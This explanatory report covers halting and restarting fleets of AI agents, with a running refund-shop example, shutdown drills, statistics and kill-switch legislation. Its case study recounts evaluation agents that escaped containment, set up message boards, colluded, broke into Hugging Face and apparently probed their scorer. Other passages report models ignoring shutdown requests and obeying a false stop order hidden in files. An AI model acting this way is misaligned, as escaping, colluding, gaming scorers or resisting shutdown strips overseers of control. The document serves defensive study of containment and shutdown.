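If all the agents start together and the servers share their capacity equally, each request gets 400 tokens a second. After 60 seconds the servers have processed 24,000 tokens of each request, or 30%. If the harness times out at that point, all 1,000 requests fail, the servers discard the partial work, and the agents retry with the same result. After ten minutes the servers have processed 240 million tokens, three times what the restart needed, but no agents are running.

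If the controller starts 100 agents at a time, each batch needs 8 million tokens and takes 20 seconds, so every request succeeds. The tenth batch finishes after 200 seconds.

| Way of restarting | Agents running after 60 seconds | Agents running after 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, 60-second timeout | 0 | 0 |
| All at once, 240-second timeout | 0 | 1,000 |
| Batches of 400, 60-second timeout | 0 | 0 |
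| Batches of 100, 60-second timeout | 300 | 1,000 |

A longer timeout also works, but no agent starts until the end, and the harness takes longer to detect a request that has really failed. With batches of 100, agents are running after an average of 110 seconds.

The largest batch that can finish in time is

timeout × server speed ÷ tokens per agent = 60 × 400,000 ÷ 80,000 = 300 agents.

The controller should stay well below this limit, because agents that have already restarted use some of the servers' capacity. Suppose each running agent uses 100 tokens a second. A first batch of 290 agents would finish in 58 seconds, but the next batch of 290 would take 63 seconds and fail. With batches of 100, even the last would take only about 26 seconds.

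To prevent the problem, servers that handle requests in order of arrival also need to drop a request once the agent that sent it has stopped waiting. The first 300 agents would get their replies within 60 seconds, and the other 700 would time out and send new requests. If the servers kept working on the 700 abandoned requests, the new ones would wait behind them and time out as well.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

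*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of breakdown. In a metastable failure, an event overloads a system and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the event has passed. In the example, the event is the simultaneous restart, and the loop consists of timeouts and retries. Waiting doesn't help, because the agents generate new work as fast as the servers discard the old. An operator has to reduce the load or break the loop.

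*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped to sustain more than half of them. The paper also attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures.

AWS's summary of its October 2025 outage describes another surge, caused by lapsed leases. A fault had made its DynamoDB database unreachable in its Northern Virginia region. AWS rents out virtual machines that run on its physical servers, and the program that manages those servers holds a lease on each one. The program needed DynamoDB to keep the leases active, so they gradually lapsed during the fault.

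DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time on 20 October, and the program began renewing leases across the region. It had so many leases to renew that the work timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the program, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB recovered, the program had a lease on every server.

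Customers could then start virtual machines again, but many of the new machines had no working network connection at first, because the system that distributes network settings had its own backlog, which it cleared at 10:36 a.m. A backlog could form at the payment service in the same way if the shop's sub-agents all got their model replies at once and then sent their refunds together.

AWS could safely clear its queues because the program could request each lease again. But some refunds in the shop's queue may already have gone through, so the shop can discard waiting requests only if its intent log still lists each refund with its key.

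The harness can reduce the surge of requests by waiting longer after each failed attempt, adding a random delay and giving up after a few tries. The controller still has to limit how many agents start at once, because 1,000 agents can overload the servers with their first requests even if they all retry this way.

### The OpenAI restart of July 2026

An orderly restart can also bring back the behavior that led to the stop. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes when the company stopped and rebuilt the software package service that its agents had turned into a message board. The events below are all from 2026.

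| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a cyber evaluation whose agents are using the board. On-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents makes the service unavailable. OpenAI takes it offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online, having blocked the known weak points and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
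| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the evaluation and blocks it from starting again |

Zhan and colleagues say the repository was wiped, while OpenAI says it preserved the old storage and rebuilt the service. Both may be true if the rebuilt service started empty and OpenAI kept the old storage as evidence. Either way, agents reached the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

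OpenAI's new blocks had some effect, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. But the agents could still reach a shared service, and the people in charge of detection and response had not understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI therefore resumed the evaluations without deciding whether the agents should be able to communicate at all.

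The model may have been another unchanged condition. OpenAI notes that the agents behind the second board had been trained while the first board and unintended internet access were available. This doesn't prove that they learned the behavior in training. If they did, wiping or rebuilding the service could not have removed it, because it would have been in the model's weights.

The new agents also had the same incentive to look outside the evaluations, whichever of two explanations for the attack is right. OpenAI says the earlier agents were looking for solutions to the evaluation's tasks. METR, which reviewed their behavior with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked.

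Leftover material caused trouble again on 19 July. Agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

OpenAI's second stop went much further. Within hours, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The company then removed the package service from that research environment and at first blocked all outbound network access for workloads there. By 23 July it had recorded every workload using that family of models as shut down. Six days later it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which was handling little traffic. A restart during those six days would have begun with part of the old system still running.

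### The laboratories' pauses and their conditions

On 25 July, OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. OpenAI says it will decide whether to re-enable models for each workload separately, subject to limits on the environment, network and prompts, and to monitoring and review. When it published its report in August, the evaluation involved was still disabled, and lower-risk cyber evaluations were not automatically cleared to restart.

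OpenAI's next pause was shorter. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares models for release. The company did not restart its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.

The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reports that an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. OpenAI appears not to have publicly announced a restart by early October.

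In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It is less clear whether the external evaluations have restarted.

Outsiders can't check whether a company is "confident". A more useful condition for restarting would name a test and a required result, for example that no agent reaches an outside address in 1,000 trial runs. The company could still choose a weak test, but outsiders could see which test it chose.

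### Who decides, and which state to trust

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* recommends verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume. This is the seventh of ten voluntary practices in the guidance, which three US agencies published on 16 October 2026: NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them.

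The agencies define a "control incident" as agents taking significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's controls. The shop's sub-agents were following the refund rule they had been given, so their overpayments probably wouldn't count, but the recovery steps are still useful to the shop.

The Vanguard USA reports that organisations should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The National Law Review adds that they should record the decision and the risk they have accepted. At the shop, the person who approves the restart should have every earlier alert, including those that on-call staff dismissed. In its report, OpenAI says it is now clarifying who is responsible for a list of decisions that includes approving restoration.

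That person also needs a new risk assessment. The National Law Review notes that one assessment can cover several runs. This is reasonable for routine work, but an assessment that missed the original fault shouldn't be used to justify the restart.

The agencies recommend rebuilding saved state from verified copies of the model weights, harness code, machine images and tool settings. The shop can't inspect its provider's weights, but it can check the code, images and settings.

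| Saved state | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The payment service's records | Use them to establish who has been paid |
| The refund queue | Remove refunds that staff have paid or customers have withdrawn |
| Harness code, machine images and tool settings | Reinstall versions that somebody has checked |
| The refund rule | Install the corrected rule and recalculate some past refunds by hand |
| Transcripts and shared notes | Keep them as evidence, and give the new sub-agents only what a person has checked |
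| Keys and leases | Issue new ones |

The refund sub-agents lose almost nothing by starting with new transcripts, because each refund takes only five seconds. Starting fresh also removes their ten copies of the faulty rule. In the larger system, replacing each 80,000-token transcript with a checked summary of 2,000 tokens would cut the model's processing time at restart from 200 seconds to 5. An agent with days of research in its transcript would lose more, so someone may need to review the transcript instead of replacing it.

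A successful backup doesn't show that the saved state works. SC Media's *How to prove ransomware recovery works* recommends restoring the state in an isolated environment first, then recording which copy passed the checks and where. It also suggests a period of extra logging before important systems return fully to service.

When a laboratory restarts training, using records of the incident as training data could teach the model to repeat it. According to the National Law Review, the agencies want recovery procedures that neither reinforce the behavior behind the incident nor make later misbehavior harder to detect.

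### Bringing the agents back in stages

Once somebody has approved the restart, the controller can bring the system back in this order:

1. Keep the gateway closed while the controller checks that nothing from the old system is still running and that staff have settled the unknown refunds or set them aside.
2. Start the monitors, logs and gateway, and check that the stop controls work.
3. Start one orchestrator and anything the sub-agents need, such as the accounting agent.
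4. Start one sub-agent, and have the gateway hold each refund until another program has checked the amount.
5. Release the refunds that pass, and add sub-agents in small batches.
6. Return to normal checks only after the full system has run without trouble for a set time.

Step 2 follows the agencies' advice to confirm, before any restart, that monitoring, logging, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. TechRadar objects that the monitoring layers named in the guidance (the model, harness, host and network) leave out identities and access tokens. This matters in a restart because an old token may still work after every process has ended. The response practices do tell organisations to revoke credentials that agents have accessed, so the gap is in monitoring how agents use their access.

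The agencies also recommend checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. The shop could run old orders through the corrected rule, using a simulated payment service, and check whether the overpayments disappear. A replay is weaker evidence when agents look for new routes. OpenAI's rebuilt service might well have passed a replay of the earlier activity on 6 July, since it had blocked the known weak points, but agents found another route two days later. The agencies partly address this by asking organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and to have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

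The trial in step 4 detects common faults quickly but can miss rare ones. A single sub-agent processes 16 refunds in 80 seconds. If one refund in four were still wrong, the chance of it getting all 16 right would be only 1% (0.75¹⁶). If one in a hundred were wrong, that chance would be 85%, and the shop would need about 300 refunds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

A trial of 300 refunds would take one sub-agent 25 minutes. During that time, the backlog would grow by 1.3 refunds a second, or about 1,900 in total, and would take more than an hour longer to clear. Ten sub-agents would finish the same trial in two and a half minutes. Since the gateway holds every refund, the shop could reasonably start all ten after the first 16 refunds pass, as long as issuing refunds is the only thing the sub-agents can do outside the system.

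The shop should also decide beforehand what will halt the restart:

- A refund differs from the independent calculation, or has no idempotency key.
- More than one model request in twenty times out, or the number of waiting retries keeps growing.
- An agent, process or message channel appears that isn't in the controller's records.
- A monitor stops reporting.
- Two orchestrators claim the same refund.

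The controller should respond to any of these by closing the gateway and starting no more agents, without waiting for a person's approval. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. A person should still decide when to try again, after finding out what has changed since the failed attempt. If timeouts caused the halt, smaller batches may be enough. If an unknown message channel caused it, the shop has to find out which agents used the channel and what they left there before starting new ones.

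The agencies' practices are strongest on containment. In the National Law Review's summary, the recovery practice includes no order for starting agents and no guidance on restart surges or duplicate work. An organisation could therefore follow the recovery practice fully and still send 1,000 agents to an overloaded model server at once.

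## Testing whether the system really stops

According to The Vanguard USA, US agencies recommend that, before any agent restarts, operators check that the shutdown mechanisms work. The shop has to stop a working copy of the system many times, under bad conditions, and look for refunds that went out anyway. Pressing Stop and watching the screen change is a poor check.

### What to measure

Six measurements describe how well a stop worked. The last column uses the figures from earlier sections to show what the shop should expect if it begins the stop by refusing new refunds at the gateway.

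| Measurement | What the shop records | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to last new action | From the order until the gateway passes its last refund request | Almost zero |
| Time to last effect | From the order until the last refund moves money | 2 seconds |
| Actions left unknown | Requests whose outcome nobody can confirm | None |
| Agents and schedules still alive | Processes, queued tasks, timers and webhooks that could still act | None after 17 seconds |
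| Access still valid | Keys, tokens and sessions that a service would still accept | None after five minutes, when the last token expires |
| Time to resume | From the order until the backlog has gone | Four hours, for a one-hour halt |

An effect should count as having happened at the moment the tool can no longer take it back. *Stop Means Stop* uses this definition, and each of its test tools writes one log entry at that moment, so the log shows whether the effect came before or after the stop.

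The shop has to wait before it can measure the time to the last effect. Suppose, as before, that the payment service may take five minutes to carry out a request and that its list of refunds may be two minutes out of date. Each test then has to run for seven minutes after the order to stop, or it could miss a late refund.

The shop should report the slowest stop as well as the average. If 99 stops take two seconds and one takes ten minutes, the average is eight seconds, which sounds acceptable, but the ten-minute stop could cost $24,000. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, gives the same warning about averages. It also argues that a test should cover the whole response, including the time people take to notice the problem and decide what to do.

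For the shop, noticing the faulty rule quickly matters most. Spotting it a minute sooner saves $2,400, while the overpayments during a graceful halt come to $80. Eurasia Review reports that in July AISI ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. An hour would be far too slow for the shop, whose queue empties in thirty seconds.

### Why a quiet dashboard proves little

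A dashboard shows only what other programs report to it. If the log service fails, the dashboard shows no new activity even while the sub-agents keep making payments. An agent's own report is no more reliable, which is why Munirathinam scored whether an agent stopped separately from whether it mentioned the halt.

A refund may still go through after the payment service acknowledges a cancellation, a sub-agent's process ends or the shop revokes a key. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes a small experiment in which a program had already scheduled an action when the stop came. When the controller only cancelled the program, the receiver accepted the action in both cases, even though the program had acknowledged the cancellation. Withdrawing the permission centrally didn't prevent the action either. When the receiver itself refused the old permission, it rejected the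 action in all four cases, including one in which the system had restarted. All 17 cases in the full test ran on one machine with harmless records, so the test shows that the check belongs at the receiver but not how real payment services behave.

A verifier needs three possible answers: stopped, not stopped and can't tell. It must not change "can't tell" to "stopped" just because time has passed. Suppose an email provider offers no way to look up, block or expire a pending message. A verifier then can't distinguish a provider with nothing left to send from one that will send a message tomorrow. Eurasia Review argues that an organisation should reduce an agent's permissions when this kind of evidence is missing.

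Lu gives the job of answering to an independent verifier. Neither the agents nor the software that carried out the shutdown may change the verifier's criteria or records, so the controller can't mark its own work. The verifier can be a simple program, because it doesn't have to understand refunds to see whether a process is still running. At the shop, it could:

- compare the payment service's list of refunds with the gateway's log, using a key that can only read
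- list the processes on every machine and everything waiting in the queue, schedulers and webhooks
- try each old key and token on a harmless status query
- send the gateway a test refund for a dummy account with the old fencing number, and check that the gateway refuses it

Lu also wants the verifier to record its evidence and anything it couldn't resolve. For example, if the verifier tried nine of the ten old tokens, the report should name the one it didn't try.

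### A drill for the refund system

The shop can run its drill on a copy of the system connected to a simulated payment service. The simulation should have the same delays as the real service and record every refund. In each trial, the ten sub-agents start on a queue of sixty refunds, a person or an automated process orders a stop within the first twenty seconds, and the verifier watches for seven minutes.

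Drills should send the stop order at random times, because some faults appear only at certain moments. Suppose the harness loses any cancellation that arrives in the ten milliseconds before it sends a refund. A sub-agent spends 0.2% of its five-second cycle in that window. With ten sub-agents out of step, about 2% of stops will catch at least one of them there. A drill that always stops at the same point in the cycle might never find the fault, but 300 random stops would have only about a 0.2% chance of missing it.

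Models can also respond differently at different stages of a job. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests at ten sampled points in recorded tasks. On one set of programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply with 1.6% of the earliest requests and 6.1% of the latest. On a set of command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B's failure rate instead fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it treated fewer of the later requests as suspicious.

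Random timing won't produce every situation that matters, so the shop has to create the others deliberately.

| Condition | How to create it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Random moment | Draw the time of the order at random | The gateway passes no refund after it closes, and the four or so in flight have a known outcome within five seconds |
| During a request | Hold back one reply, with the refund paid in half the trials and dropped in the rest | The controller lists the refund as unknown, and a retry with the original key leaves the customer with exactly one refund |
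| One sub-agent unreachable | Cut the seventh sub-agent's link to the controller but leave its link to the gateway | The gateway refuses all its new requests |
| Log service down | Switch off the log service before the order | The system stops on time, and the verifier answers "can't tell" until it has enough evidence from other records |
| Orchestrator already dead | Kill the orchestrator a few seconds before the order | The controller reaches all ten sub-agents, and no standby starts replacements |

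The shop should repeat the unreachable case with the gateway's check on fencing numbers switched off, since some services don't check them. The lease is then the only protection, and the sub-agent passes if its last refund goes through no more than 13 seconds after it last renewed the lease.

The test with a dead orchestrator checks a common design. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an orchestrator signal its sub-agents to shut down when somebody shuts it down. A crashed orchestrator can't send that signal, so the framework also recommends a time limit that ends orphaned agents, along with caps on how many sub-agents can run and how often they can call outside services. The time limit has to suit the work. One minute would be too long for the refund sub-agents, because they would empty the queue 30 seconds after losing their orchestrator.

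In every trial, the verifier's answer must also match the simulated payment service's complete record. If the verifier reports "stopped" and a refund goes through four minutes later, both the stop and the verifier have failed. The verifier's wrong answer is the more serious failure because the shop would have relied on it.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the system passes 300 trials without a failure. This doesn't show that it never fails. If it really failed once in every hundred stops, it would still pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Statisticians therefore say that the failure rate has a 95% upper bound of about 1%. For *n* independent trials without a failure,

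95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Pollard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling and replaying agents' work, reports that none of 122 groups of processes broke a rule on shared limits, giving an upper bound of 2.4% on the violation rate. This bound covers only groups in which the process that finished the work still held its lease. Weaker versions of the control did exceed the limit in the same tests, so the tests could detect a failure. The shop can check its own drill by breaking the stop on purpose, for instance by leaving one sub-agent out of the controller's record, and seeing whether the verifier detects the fault.

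The trials must be independent. If the shop stops ten sub-agents thirty times, it has thirty trials, not 300, because all ten depend on the same gateway and controller. Biyani and colleagues sent each model sixty requests per task, but they similarly calculated their margins of error from whole tasks because responses within a task may resemble one another.

If the shop divides 300 trials equally among the five conditions in the drill, each condition gets 60 trials and has an upper bound of 4.9%. Getting every bound down to 1% takes 1,500 trials. At seven minutes per trial, that takes 175 hours on one copy of the system, or about 17.5 hours on ten copies running in parallel.

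The count of clean trials should restart after the system changes. Lu requires renewed checking when the relevant configuration changes, and Eurasia Review lists a new model, an added tool, a wider permission and a change in how agents delegate. The shop won't want to run 1,500 trials after every small update, so it might run a few dozen after minor changes and the full set before giving the agents new powers. The count should also restart after somebody fixes a fault, because the earlier clean trials were run on a different system.

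This arithmetic doesn't apply to an agent that is trying to avoid being stopped, because it chooses when to fail. It might also recognise a drill and behave well until the real system is running. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges recognised tests built from real developers' conversations less often than tests built from benchmark tasks. The shop should therefore use realistic orders and customer messages in its test copy.

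### Drills and results published so far

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published in November 2026, proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything. It should test the agents as a team and give them no access to its systems until they pass. The article recommends testing teams because, in the Hugging Face incident, agents that were meant to work separately organised an attack together.

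No organisation appears to have published the results of such a drill on a working team of agents. The closest are probably the Airlock tests described earlier, which did not cover all the conditions in the shop's drill.

*Stop Means Stop* tested the controls in six agent frameworks, mostly with small fixed programs in place of models. Every framework had at least one control that didn't do what its name implied. Five could pause for a person's approval before an action, and in all five a parallel action took effect during the pause. When live models ran on unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. One framework didn't let programmers attach the framework's own timeout to a tool that it couldn't cancel, while another kept the caller waiting past the deadline and the action took effect anyway. An outside gate blocked every violation measured when all effects had to pass through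 it.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a compromised payment agent in a system of ten agents with three levels of delegation. The revocation of its authority took time to spread down the chain, and agents kept acting until it reached them. The results varied between runs, depending on what each agent was doing at the time. This further supports random timing, though the simulation contained no real agents or services.

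*ShutdownMod* is much larger but covers only single agents. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 150 recorded tasks. They sent six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine. The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with developers.

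Even low rates like these add up in a team. If each of ten sub-agents independently ignored 3.6% of stop requests, all ten would stop only 69% of the time (0.964¹⁰). On the two benchmarks, most of the agents that didn't comply issued another command without refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them. The harness in those tests did not run the commands, so the rates measure the models' replies, not their effects.

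When Biyani and colleagues sent requests without signatures, Claude Fable 5's rate of non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, which may be sensible caution. When they hid a false shutdown request in files the agents were reading, Fable 5 stopped in 1 of 32 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26. The shop's drill should include a false stop order in a customer's message, and the system passes that test if nothing stops.

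### What the law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A system that pays shop refunds probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the duty may never apply to it.

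Perez objects that the Act doesn't define a safe state for such a halt. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them when they have reason to think there is a serious risk, but doesn't specify who may order this, on what evidence, or when the system may run again. An organisation could therefore install a stop button without knowing whether the shop's graceful halt, with four refunds still going through, would count as safe.

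In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

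The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The shop is far below both limits, but its model supplier may not be. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government could order a company to reduce a model's computing power, disable one capability or shut the model down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and confirm that it had complied, which officials could check with audits and inspections. To the shop, such an order would look like a sudden loss of the model, so that condition is also worth adding to the drill.

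Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

Senator John Kennedy planned a separate kill switch bill in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that there was no timetable for a vote. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the software's supplier or the customer's own technology chief gets to use the switch, which matters more to ordinary businesses.

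Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven have binding requirements about stopping, and none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to resume. The shop's drill is also incomplete. It tests whether a stop reaches every agent, but the shop needs separate tests of whether it can save the agents' state and restart from it.

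An operator that lacks the technical ability to apply a legal order narrowly may have to stop more than the order requires. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

Perez also studied about 1,400 reports of harm in the public AI Incident Database. Two language models from different companies classified each incident separately, following rules he had set in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but hadn't happened, cases of harms such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system, while cases involving physical harms or agents mostly lacked the technical means.

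In many of these incidents, nobody may have tried to stop anything, so the 80% is not a failure rate for stop controls. The database also depends on what people report, and systems stopped before they did any harm are less likely to appear in it. Two models can make the same mistake, especially when judging from a news report whether a stop would have been possible. The difference between legal and technical obstacles is plausible, but it rests on thousands of such judgements.
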